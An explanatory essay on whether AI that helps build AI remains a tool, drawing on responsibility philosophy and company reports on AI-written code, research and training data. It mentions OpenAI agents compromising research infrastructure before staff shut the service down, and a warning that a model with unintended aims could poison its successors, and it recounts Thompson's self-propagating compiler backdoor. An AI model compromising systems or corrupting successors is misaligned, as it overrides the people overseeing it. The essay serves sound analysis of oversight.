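# When AI Helps Build AI: The Limits of Calling It a Tool

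## What calling AI a tool claims

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use their models to write code, run experiments, produce training material, and score and adjust the next models. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that develop them, a change from even a year earlier. Many engineers and philosophers nevertheless describe AI as a tool, like a lathe or a spreadsheet. To call AI a tool is to claim that people do the building and that they are responsible for the results. People often treat an argument for one of these claims as an argument for the other, although the two depend on different facts.

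### How companies make a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with the code that uses them to turn an input into an output. The parameters come from training rather than being written by hand, and most of a developer's work goes into preparing, running and correcting that training.

Engineers first write code that defines the network, spreads the calculation over thousands of chips and keeps it running when some chips fail. Other staff assemble the data, much of it text from the internet, remove duplicates and junk, and decide how much of each kind to include. In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text. The training program compares each prediction with the real fragment and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. A run can take three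 months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

The model produced by that run continues text fluently but follows instructions badly. Post-training makes it usable. The model trains on examples of good answers and also attempts tasks itself, after which the training program strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring attempts. During evaluation, staff measure what the model can do, how often it goes wrong and whether it could help someone cause serious harm. Managers then decide whom to release it to and with what safeguards. The company's own researchers often use the model in their work before the public has access.

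Engineers can state exactly how a parameter changes during training, but they usually cannot explain why the finished model gave a particular answer. This was already true when people wrote all the training code, so engineers' inability to explain a model is not, on its own, evidence that AI has taken over the work of building it.

### How the two claims come apart

A thought experiment in Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) separates the question of who builds something from the question of who is responsible for it. Someone launches a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm, a piece of hostile software, in each one it finds. The program learns which line of attack works best on each kind of machine, and after a while neither its designer nor its user can say precisely how it gets in. No person devised the technique it now uses, so the claim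 that people do the building seems false for that part of the work. But in Johnson's view, the designer and the user are still responsible for the damage, because they chose to release something whose workings and consequences they might not understand.

She would disagree with the first half of that reading. The program learns as its programmers set it up to learn, and she thinks that is enough to tie its behaviour to them. But this only establishes who started the process, not who worked out the technique.

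### The instrumental view

Johnson, a philosopher of technology, is one of the main sources for the instrumental view, on which technology serves as a means to human ends. She begins from a standard account of what makes behaviour an action open to moral judgement. An agent's inner mental state, which includes an intention to act, causes an outward bodily event. The event has an effect on the world, and that effect can help or harm someone. Computers plausibly meet every requirement except the mental state. Even if a computer's states counted as mental, she argues, they would not include an intention that arises from freedom, so computers are not moral agents.

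Johnson also argues that artifacts are neither inert nor morally neutral. A designer makes an artifact respond to certain inputs in certain ways, and it will still respond that way after the designer has gone. Johnson's example is a landmine that kills a child years after a battle. Neither the designer nor the soldiers meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Moral judgement should therefore consider the designer, the artifact and the user together.

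Johnson's argument is weakest on systems that learn. She says that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters morally, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents. If nobody can know, she can't rule it out. Her account of responsibility still holds, because we can hold designers and users responsible without first proving that the machine is not a moral agent. Her assumption that the designer is human is a harder problem. She would reply that even future systems will be direct or indirect products of human decisions, but when a model does part of the designing, that reply depends almost entirely on the indirect connection.

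In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010) argues that people determine what robots do, whether they specify the behaviour, the intelligence behind it, or only how the robot acquires that intelligence. (By "slaves" she means servants that people own.) However many steps are involved, the process begins with someone's deliberate decision to make the robot. She therefore treats responsibility as she would for any other tool. The operator is ordinarily at fault for damage, and the manufacturer may be if poor manufacture caused it.

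Bryson asks whether a metaphor is accurate and whether it is appropriate, and these questions correspond closely to the claims about building and answering. Much of her case concerns what is appropriate. She fears that if institutions can blame a machine, the people in charge of it will do less. For example, if the 6 a.m. Sunday train fails to stop at an unstaffed station, nobody is there to apologise or find the passenger a taxi to the airport.

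Bryson's claim about accuracy is hard to deny, but that is partly because so little has to be true for it to hold. A programmer who writes a routine line by line and a company that tells a model to design its own replacement have both made deliberate decisions, and her argument covers both without giving a way to distinguish them.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), is the best-known recent statement of the view. They use the phrase to describe present AI, predict its foreseeable future and prescribe how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They call AI a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this takes neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. In remarks that O'Reilly published, Narayanan does not expect an exception even for recursive self-improvement, in which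 AI designs and builds its own successors, each better at building the next.

The description dates from April 2025 and needs checking against how companies work now. That check could not refute the prescription, since someone might argue that people should stay in control precisely because they have begun to hand the work over.

Some philosophers think that calling even ordinary software an "instrument" understates its influence. A search engine, for example, shapes what its users see by ranking results. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cites Peter-Paul Verbeek's description of such technologies as "active mediators" of human action. This is an objection to treating tools as neutral, but it does not show that the people behind them bear any less responsibility.

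Writers on AI risk use "tool" more narrowly, to describe how a system behaves. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, criticised a research group concerned with superintelligent AI, partly for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it for the user to follow or ignore. An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. The essayist Gwern replied, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that agents would outcompete tools. He argued that agents avoid the delay of human approval, and that a system that can act can also become more capable by choosing its own training data, tuning its own settings and helping to design itself. Developers now delegate core research tasks to AI agents, models that take many steps towards a goal by themselves, for example by running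 code and reading the results. Such an agent could still be a tool in Bryson's sense, which depends on who made it and who is responsible for it.

### Four conditions

A test that can separate the programmer from the company in Bryson's case has to look at what people actually do. For any given piece of work, the tool description fits when four conditions hold:

1. A person sets the goal.
2. A person understands the method.
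3. A person checks the result.
4. A fault can be traced to a person's decision.

This working test has no standing in law, and no philosopher proposed it in this form. It derives from the two conditions philosophers usually require before they blame someone. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives these as control over the action and adequate awareness of it. Setting the goal is the clearest form of control over building something. Understanding the method and checking the result provide the awareness. Tracing a fault leads to whoever had, or should have had, both control and awareness.

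Different people can meet different conditions, as they do in any large engineering project. The conditions can also be met in part, since a manager who reads one change in fifty is still doing some checking. "Method" here means how the work is done, such as the training procedure or the design of an experiment. If it meant the inner workings of the finished model, no large neural network would meet the condition, including those that people built without AI's help.

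Failing to meet a condition for responsibility does not always excuse a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems blameless. But if he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign warning what the button did, most philosophers think his ignorance does not excuse him, at least not completely.

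A stricter school replies that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew at some earlier point that it was wrong to stay ignorant. If he threw the booklet away without thinking, he may never have known this. The same dispute applies to a company that stops reading what its models write. On the majority view, its ignorance is no defence if it ought to have looked. On the stricter view, blame depends largely on whether anyone knew at the time that it was wrong to stop. If nobody did, the result may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone should answer but no person meets the usual conditions of blame.

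### Tools that make tools

Other technologies took part in their own production before AI did. A compiler translates the source code programmers write into the binary instructions a machine runs. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it translates, so that the current version can compile the next. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained a small example of this in his Turing Award lecture.

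*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to make the C compiler accept a new code, `\v`, for the vertical tab character. The existing compiler rejects any source that uses `\v` because its binary contains no meaning for the code. So the programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the compiler's source and compiles it. The new binary accepts `\v`, so the programmer can now replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. After that, the number no longer appears in that part of the source, but each binary passes it to the next.

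All four conditions hold. A person wanted the compiler to handle the vertical tab and knew how it would come to do so. That person can test the output and, if tabs come out wrong, look for the mistake in a change somebody made.

Chip design is a larger loop of the same sort. Engineers describe what a circuit should do, and software arranges and connects the components, which are too numerous to place by hand. That software runs on earlier chips, and better chips make for better design software. Engineers don't inspect every wire, but they set the targets for speed and power, simulate the design, and test it against its specification. Other engineers wrote the layout methods and can explain them. Engineers can also trace faults. When Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to certain divisions in 1994, the cause was missing entries in a lookup table.

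Compilers and chips are tools that make tools, so AI could help make AI and still be a tool. Chan and colleagues, who also raise the chip example, suggest that AI may differ in how much each generation contributes to the next. With AI, that contribution grows as models take over more of the tasks that people used to do.

But human checking can fail even with a compiler, as Thompson showed. He altered the C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second alteration, which detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both alterations into the new binary. He compiled this version once, installed it as the official compiler and deleted the alterations from the source. Every later compiler built with that binary would carry the fault, and so would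 every login program, although the source of both was clean. He concluded that no amount of scrutiny of source code protects people who rely on code they did not wholly create.

Checking is the first of the four conditions to fail. Programmers can read every line of the source code and find nothing. Thompson planted the fault, so it originates in a person's decision, but an investigator with only the source code could not trace it back to him. His lecture shows that such a fault can pass down the chain, but not how often this happens. In AI development, a fault could also arise without anyone planting it. Chan and colleagues warn that a model with unintended aims could "poison" the development of its successors.

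The computer scientist David Wheeler described a remedy for compilers in his doctoral dissertation. An investigator compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with a second compiler of independent origin, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary has not been tampered with, the final binary should match it bit for bit, because the same source compiled in the same way ought to give the same binary. Trained models can't be checked this way, because two training runs on identical data that start from different random numbers produce different parameters. A mismatch between two models therefore doesn't show that either has a fault.

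## AI that writes the code and runs the experiments

Thompson warned about code written by somebody else. At AI companies, a model now usually writes that code. It is easier to see who does what in software than in any other part of AI development, because the companies' repositories, where programmers keep shared code, record where each change came from.

### From request to merge

To change the official version of a company's code, an engineer usually edits a copy and proposes the change to colleagues in a pull request. Automated tests run on the proposal, and a reviewer reads it and either asks for corrections or accepts it. Once the change is accepted, it merges into the official version, which everyone else builds on. A few years ago, people did all of this except running the tests.

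*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how it was using its Claude models in May 2026, describes a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computer cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, changing one setting at a time, until it isolated an obscure debugging flag that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

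The engineer told Claude to stop the crashes and let it choose the method. Before a change to Anthropic's codebase can merge, it must pass an automated reviewer, which is also Claude. Engineers still direct and review the work, but they type little of it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the repair. People opened the task and approved the outcome, and Claude did most of the work in between.

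Anthropic compares the tasks it gives Claude to the stages of a career. A new employee might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load, and work out the approach alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. The crashing jobs were a problem of the second kind, which Claude now handles well. Anthropic still sees large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

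### What the code figures count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released Claude Code, an agent that edits and runs code instead of suggesting snippets for an engineer to paste in. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure covers only lines merged into production that the company's attribution software could trace to Claude.

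That software misses some of Claude's lines, and ordinary programs generate some of the remaining code. People therefore typed fewer than 200 of every 1,000 merged lines, and possibly far fewer.

A line counts as Claude's whether an engineer dictated its logic or only asked Claude to fix a crash, so the count doesn't show who designed the software. Lines also differ in importance. One line that sets how quickly a model adjusts its parameters can matter more to the finished model than a thousand lines of tests.

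Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer overseeing it thought a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save the company four years of work if it would never have spent that time on them.

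Even if engineers really did write code of the same quality eight times as fast, their output would not rise eightfold, because they also do other things. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that Anthropic applies to its own organisation, gives the size of the effect. If coding takes up a fraction *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast, the work as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

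Suppose coding takes 40% of an engineer's week and becomes eight times as fast. The week's work then takes 65% of the time it used to, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be under 1.7 times.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because earlier research found that developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Outsiders have trouble getting a more reliable estimate. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had unusual access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found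 most informative.

### Who reads the code

Unread code piles up when it is written faster than people can review it. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, which is one reason the automated reviewer matters. It checks each proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects. In a retrospective analysis, the company found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site, before they reached the public.

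Catching a third of these bugs is more impressive than it sounds, because all of them had already got past the people responsible for the code. But the sample includes only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs people do catch would get past Claude. A company would need to know that before replacing its human reviewers.

The analysis is also limited because it covers code that Anthropic credits its engineers with writing, whereas the reviewer now reads code that mostly comes from Claude. A model may overlook a mistake for the same reason it made it. Wheeler's check on a suspect compiler worked because the second compiler had an independent origin, but a Claude reviewer is not independent of a Claude author. The shared origin may matter little, but only a test on Claude's own bugs could show that.

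Automated tests are the other check that takes no human time, and there is better evidence about how well they can replace a reviewer. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark that gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and scores its fix with the project's tests. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026) asked whether maintainers of such projects would accept the fixes that passed.

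METR recruited four active maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treated a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore scores 50%.

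Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests, and 35 points lower without the adjustment.

Many of the rejections were for quality problems, such as verbose code or code that ignored the project's conventions. Some of this is tolerable, although it makes later changes harder. Other rejected changes broke something elsewhere in the program or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they had passed the tests.

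The study doesn't show that half of the code models write today is unacceptable. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from 2025. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a reviewer objected, and METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults. The results also suggest that models were improving. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from code that failed the tests to code that worked but was badly written, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code.

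This fits Anthropic's account of its own code. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by May 2026, though they didn't all agree. Newer models haven't obviously made the tests a stronger check, since a test can only detect the faults its author thought to test for.

Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either, since maintainers who reject a third of the changes their own projects once accepted are applying a good deal of personal taste. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of how coding agents fix slow software, cites earlier research in which projects merged most of the changes that Claude Code proposed, but nearly half of those only after a person had revised them. It also cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which merging was a poor guide to the code's quality afterwards. When a company reports that code has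 merged, we learn that someone or something approved it, but much less about how good the check was.

### Making training code faster

Much of the code at an AI company exists to run experiments. A researcher picks a question, designs a comparison that could answer it, writes the code, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. AI models are much better at some of these steps than at others.

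AI models are strongest when someone has already set the goal and the measure of success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times.

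The possible gain depends on how wasteful the starting code is, and engineers have already worked hard on the code for large training runs, so these results don't mean that Anthropic now trains its models 52 times as fast. They are useful for comparing models with each other, or a model with a person, on identical code. But the human figure covers at most one working day, and Anthropic doesn't report how far a person would get in a month.

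People wrote the starting code and the checks for this test. They can also read the faster program, since it is ordinary code, and work out what Claude changed. So Claude chooses the method, but the setup makes its choice easy to test.

### A research project without a human plan

In April 2026 Anthropic published a project that left far more to its agents. The project addressed an AI safety question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters because people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, and researchers can study that problem now by having a weak model teach a strong one.

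The measure has a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does the task alone. The ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Researchers then train the strong model on the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong, and work out how much of the gap it closes:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling was 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half the gap.

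Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings with other agents working in parallel and tried again. In the invented example above, the researchers would have brought the strong model to about 65% and the agents to more than 79%.

The agents worked for 800 hours in total, using about $18,000 of computing, whereas two people working normal hours put in about 80 hours in a week. The results might be quite different if both had worked equal hours. But a company choosing how to spend its money may not care much about the extra hours, since $18,000 is a small sum in AI research and the agents can all work at once.

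More seriously, the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The agents had many hours to raise a score, and a method found that way can depend on peculiarities of the test. Human researchers make the same mistake, but an agent that can try hundreds of variations has more chances to find something that works only on that test.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. Anthropic describes setting the direction as the only meaningful human role in the project. That role included deciding what the score would measure, and this choice may partly explain why the method failed to carry over.

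### Choosing the next step

A researcher investigating a failed training run makes many small decisions about what to look at next. Anthropic tested whether Claude makes these decisions well, using records of sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems.

The company found 129 moments when a researcher took a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

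Anthropic had picked moments at which it already knew that the researcher had gone wrong, so this result doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the company's researchers. As a check, the company ran the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Together, the two results give a rough estimate of when Claude would win overall. If *f* is the share of a researcher's decisions that resemble the detours, Claude wins a fraction 0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*) of all decisions, which exceeds one half only if *f* is above about 0.68. Researchers would have to go wrong at more than two-thirds of their decision points before it made sense to let Claude choose every step. That seems unlikely for people whose projects mostly succeed, although the estimate assumes that the two samples Anthropic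 selected are typical of good and bad decisions.

A researcher could still gain from asking Claude for a second opinion if they can tell which opinion is better. The judge in the test could tell partly because it had access to the session's outcome. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is the more informative part of the result, because the moments and the human choices stayed the same while the models changed.

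### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes the same division of labour across a whole research organisation. OpenAI reported that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by that month. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

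The most quoted number in the report is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, the agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. OpenAI calculates agent-workdays by adding up the agents' running time, including that of agents started by other agents, and dividing by eight hours. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, 3.1 workdays is 24.8 hours of running time, which several agents can accumulate within one human workday by running in parallel. Six hours an agent spends on a dead end count the same as six hours spent solving the problem.

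Nor does every researcher work this way. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. ("Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure.)

OpenAI also used an automated classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and these may well include many of the open-ended ones.

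A second report from OpenAI in November suggests that agents need less human help than before. The Rundown AI reports that in October, agents completed 35% of delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks without any human help, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. Researchers changed which tasks they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at. Results also varied widely by kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

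To find out what researchers use agents for, OpenAI sorted the agents' output using a classification from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The classification divides AI research into deciding what to do, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents wrote more in every category in August than in January, and their output grew markedly in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

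That last finding is weaker evidence of human control than it appears. OpenAI measured the share in tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces, so planning would be a small share even if agents did a lot of it. A decision to drop one line of research and double the computing for another fits in a sentence, while the code to carry it out may run to thousands of lines.

OpenAI's direct description of who decides is more useful. According to OpenAI, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They used that last power in July, when the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, shut down the service in which the agents trained, and restored it with much tighter restrictions.

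People's advantage in ideas may be less secure. In interviews for the November report, according to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's main models, came from people. But they said the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about the first stage of training for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage.

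### A paper from start to finish

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people step in at many points in the process. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) examines what happens when they mostly don't. It describes The AI Scientist, a system that takes a topic in machine learning and produces a complete research paper.

It begins by building a collection of ideas, each with an explanation of why it might be interesting and a plan for testing it. It searches the existing literature and discards any idea that is too close to published work. It then writes the code for an experiment and runs it in four stages: a first working version, tuning, the main experiments, and experiments that remove one component at a time to see which matter. At each stage it tries many versions and carries the best one forward. It writes notes after each experiment,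 then uses them and its graphs to write the paper, looking up references as it goes. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, then scores the result.

With the organisers' permission, the team submitted three of these papers to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference in 2025. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average threshold for acceptance. The organisers said they would probably have accepted it, but the team had decided beforehand to withdraw all three.

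The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The researchers reviewed the papers themselves and thought one was good enough for the workshop and none for the conference. The system's typical faults included shallow ideas, code that didn't implement the idea being tested, and citations that didn't support the text. Its papers improved steadily as the underlying models did, and the models it used are now well out of date, so these faults are a poor guide to what a similar system could do today.

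People gave the system the workshop's theme and picked the most promising results at each stage, but they didn't edit the papers or the code. Yamada and colleagues argue that this selection only saved money, because the system would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true of how the papers were produced, but the team also had to decide which ones to submit, partly by checking whether the code implemented the idea. Someone would have had to do the same with a larger set of papers.

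The Automated Reviewer couldn't easily have taken over that job. Yamada and colleagues report that it predicts a conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers do. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66% on papers from 2025, the same as for human reviewers in a 2021 study. But the human reviewers wrongly accepted only 17% of the weak papers and wrongly rejected 52% of the good ones. The Automated Reviewer wrongly rejected 17% of the good papers and wrongly accepted 52% of the weak ones, so it was no better than a coin toss at keeping out bad research.

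### How the four conditions fare

People still set the goals in all these cases, but the goals have become broader. An engineer who once asked for a particular function now asks an agent to fix the crashes, and The AI Scientist needed only a theme. Broader requests leave more decisions to the agent, including some that would have counted as goals in their own right when people did the work.

People can understand a method without having chosen it. Managers have always approved work they didn't design, and they could understand it by reading it or asking its author. People can also understand a method Claude chose by reading the code and experiment records, but often nobody takes the time. Anthropic quotes one employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments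 had gone wrong. Attendance has declined as researchers take their problems to agents, and one team has stopped holding sessions. The problems probably get solved faster, but fewer people learn how the infrastructure works.

Checking is under the most pressure. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code. If everyone merges eight times as much, reading all of it with the same care would take eight hours. Engineers save time by not typing, but that much reading would still fill the day and leave no time to decide what to build. Anthropic gives no figure for how much of its code a person reads in full. That people check a shrinking share is inferred from the volume of code and the bottleneck in review, but the inference is hard to avoid unless engineers now read several times faster.

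When a line of code causes a fault, an investigator can still find out who approved it, because the repository records who approved each change. But that person may only have accepted a change that had passed its tests and satisfied the automated reviewer. Agents now do much of the tracing as well. Claude found the debugging flag that was crashing jobs at Anthropic. Because it could reproduce the crash reliably, an engineer could confirm the cause by switching the flag on and off, without following Claude's search.

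## Training data written by models

Models now write much of the training data. There is too much of this data for anyone to read, whereas an engineer can read a pull request.

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written or selected. Companies want it partly because they are running short of material from people. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Model-written text can also be easier to learn from. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human solution to a maths problem that opens with the final answer. The person worked the answer out first and then moved it to the top, but a model that produces one token at a time would have to guess it.

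The model that writes the data is the teacher, and the model that trains on it is the student. Engineers call the process distillation.

### From seed to student

A pipeline for synthetic data starts from seeds, which are examples or passages that set the subject matter. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began *Self-Instruct* with only 175 seeds, each an instruction with a sample answer, which they and their labmates wrote by hand. Later projects mostly take passages from web pages, books and code. People choose the sources, and a program usually picks the passages. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, the best web pages were picked by small classifiers trained on about a million labels that a model wrote.

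The teacher then generates new material from the seeds. In *Self-Instruct*, a program prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, with eight instructions at a time to generate more. Six of the eight came from people and two from GPT-3's own earlier output. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction.

A person writes the prompts for this step, and a careless prompt produces thousands of near-copies. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that when a team built the open dataset SYNTH, a single large model kept reusing the same few phrasings, even when they rotated its instructions. The team instead had a program choose each question's settings at random, such as its type, its difficulty and the kind of user asking. They also decided that a fifth of the questions should call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, because a student model trained only on confident answers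 learns to answer everything. The team thus decided how cautious the student should be, though nobody read the resulting questions one by one.

Developers then filter the generated data. *Self-Instruct* discarded any instruction that overlapped too closely with an existing one, mentioned images, or was too long or too short. These rules don't check whether an answer is right. Where possible, newer pipelines run the code and compare maths answers with known solutions. Where the Phi-4 team had no reliable solution, they had a model answer each question several times. They dropped the question if all the answers agreed (too easy) or if none did (too hard, or unclear), and otherwise took the most common answer as correct. This works well when the model's mistakes vary, but if it makes the same mistake most of the time, that mistake is treated as the correct answer.

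A good filter adds information the teacher didn't reliably have, which helps explain how a student can outperform its teacher. Phi-4 scored 80.4% on a competition maths benchmark, while its teacher, GPT-4o, scored 74.6%.

*Self-Instruct* also reports how much of its data a person read, which few papers do. One of its authors checked 200 of the 52,445 instructions, with one example for each. Of these, 92% described a valid task, but only 58% had an acceptable answer and 54% were sound in every part. The team still trained GPT-3 on the whole dataset. The model's score on unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100, close to the 40.8 of a model that OpenAI had trained with human-written examples. Even a wrong answer shows a model the form an answer should take, which was mainly what GPT-3 needed to learn. Abdin and colleagues, who were teaching facts and reasoning, found that minor errors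 in a seed could badly damage the documents derived from it.

Someone then decides how much of each kind of data the student model will see. The Phi-4 team trained smaller models on different mixtures and compared them. Two mixtures with more synthetic data scored slightly better on average than the one the team chose. But an experimental model trained only on synthetic data had scored almost 15 points lower than its predecessor on a trivia benchmark, so the team decided not to maximise the average and gave up a little of it to keep more web text. In the final mixture, 40% of the tokens were synthetic and another 15% came from web pages that a model had rewritten.

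Most of the decisions are made before training starts. Phi-4 was trained on its synthetic data almost 14 times, including any errors the filters missed.

### What companies disclose

The *Self-Instruct* dataset held 82,439 short examples. Two years later, the Phi-4 team generated about 400 billion tokens in 50 broad types of dataset.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used far less model-written data, about 800,000 samples, but used it late in training, where it had a large effect on how the model reasons. DeepSeek had a partly trained version of R1 attempt each reasoning question several times, kept the correct attempts, and threw out any that mixed languages or were hard to read. This produced about 600,000 samples. The rest covered subjects such as writing and translation. DeepSeek trained R1 on all of these samples, and also used them to train smaller models built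 on Qwen and Llama, open models from Alibaba and Meta. Human annotators verified some of the outputs, but the samples average more than 5,000 tokens, so reading them all would take one person about a century of full-time work.

The amounts in 2026 are much larger. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says that a contractor, DatologyAI, generated more than 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, an open model from the company Arcee. Most of this was rewritten web text, such as an article turned into questions and answers. The model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mixture of 20 trillion. The report's description of the data doesn't give the synthetic share of the mixture, but it would be about 40% if everything DatologyAI generated was included. One person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 200,000 working years to read 8 trillion tokens,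 so people can look at samples and summary statistics but have to trust the filters for the rest.

*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists several kinds of synthetic code data in a corpus of 10.6 trillion tokens, including code reviews, translations between programming languages and explanations for learners. SYNTH goes furthest, because its creators trained models on nothing else. Models derived its almost 80 billion tokens mostly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. These reports come from relatively small developers. *It's All Training* notes that many frontier labs have built their own synthetic datasets but that none is public, so outsiders know least about the most important models.

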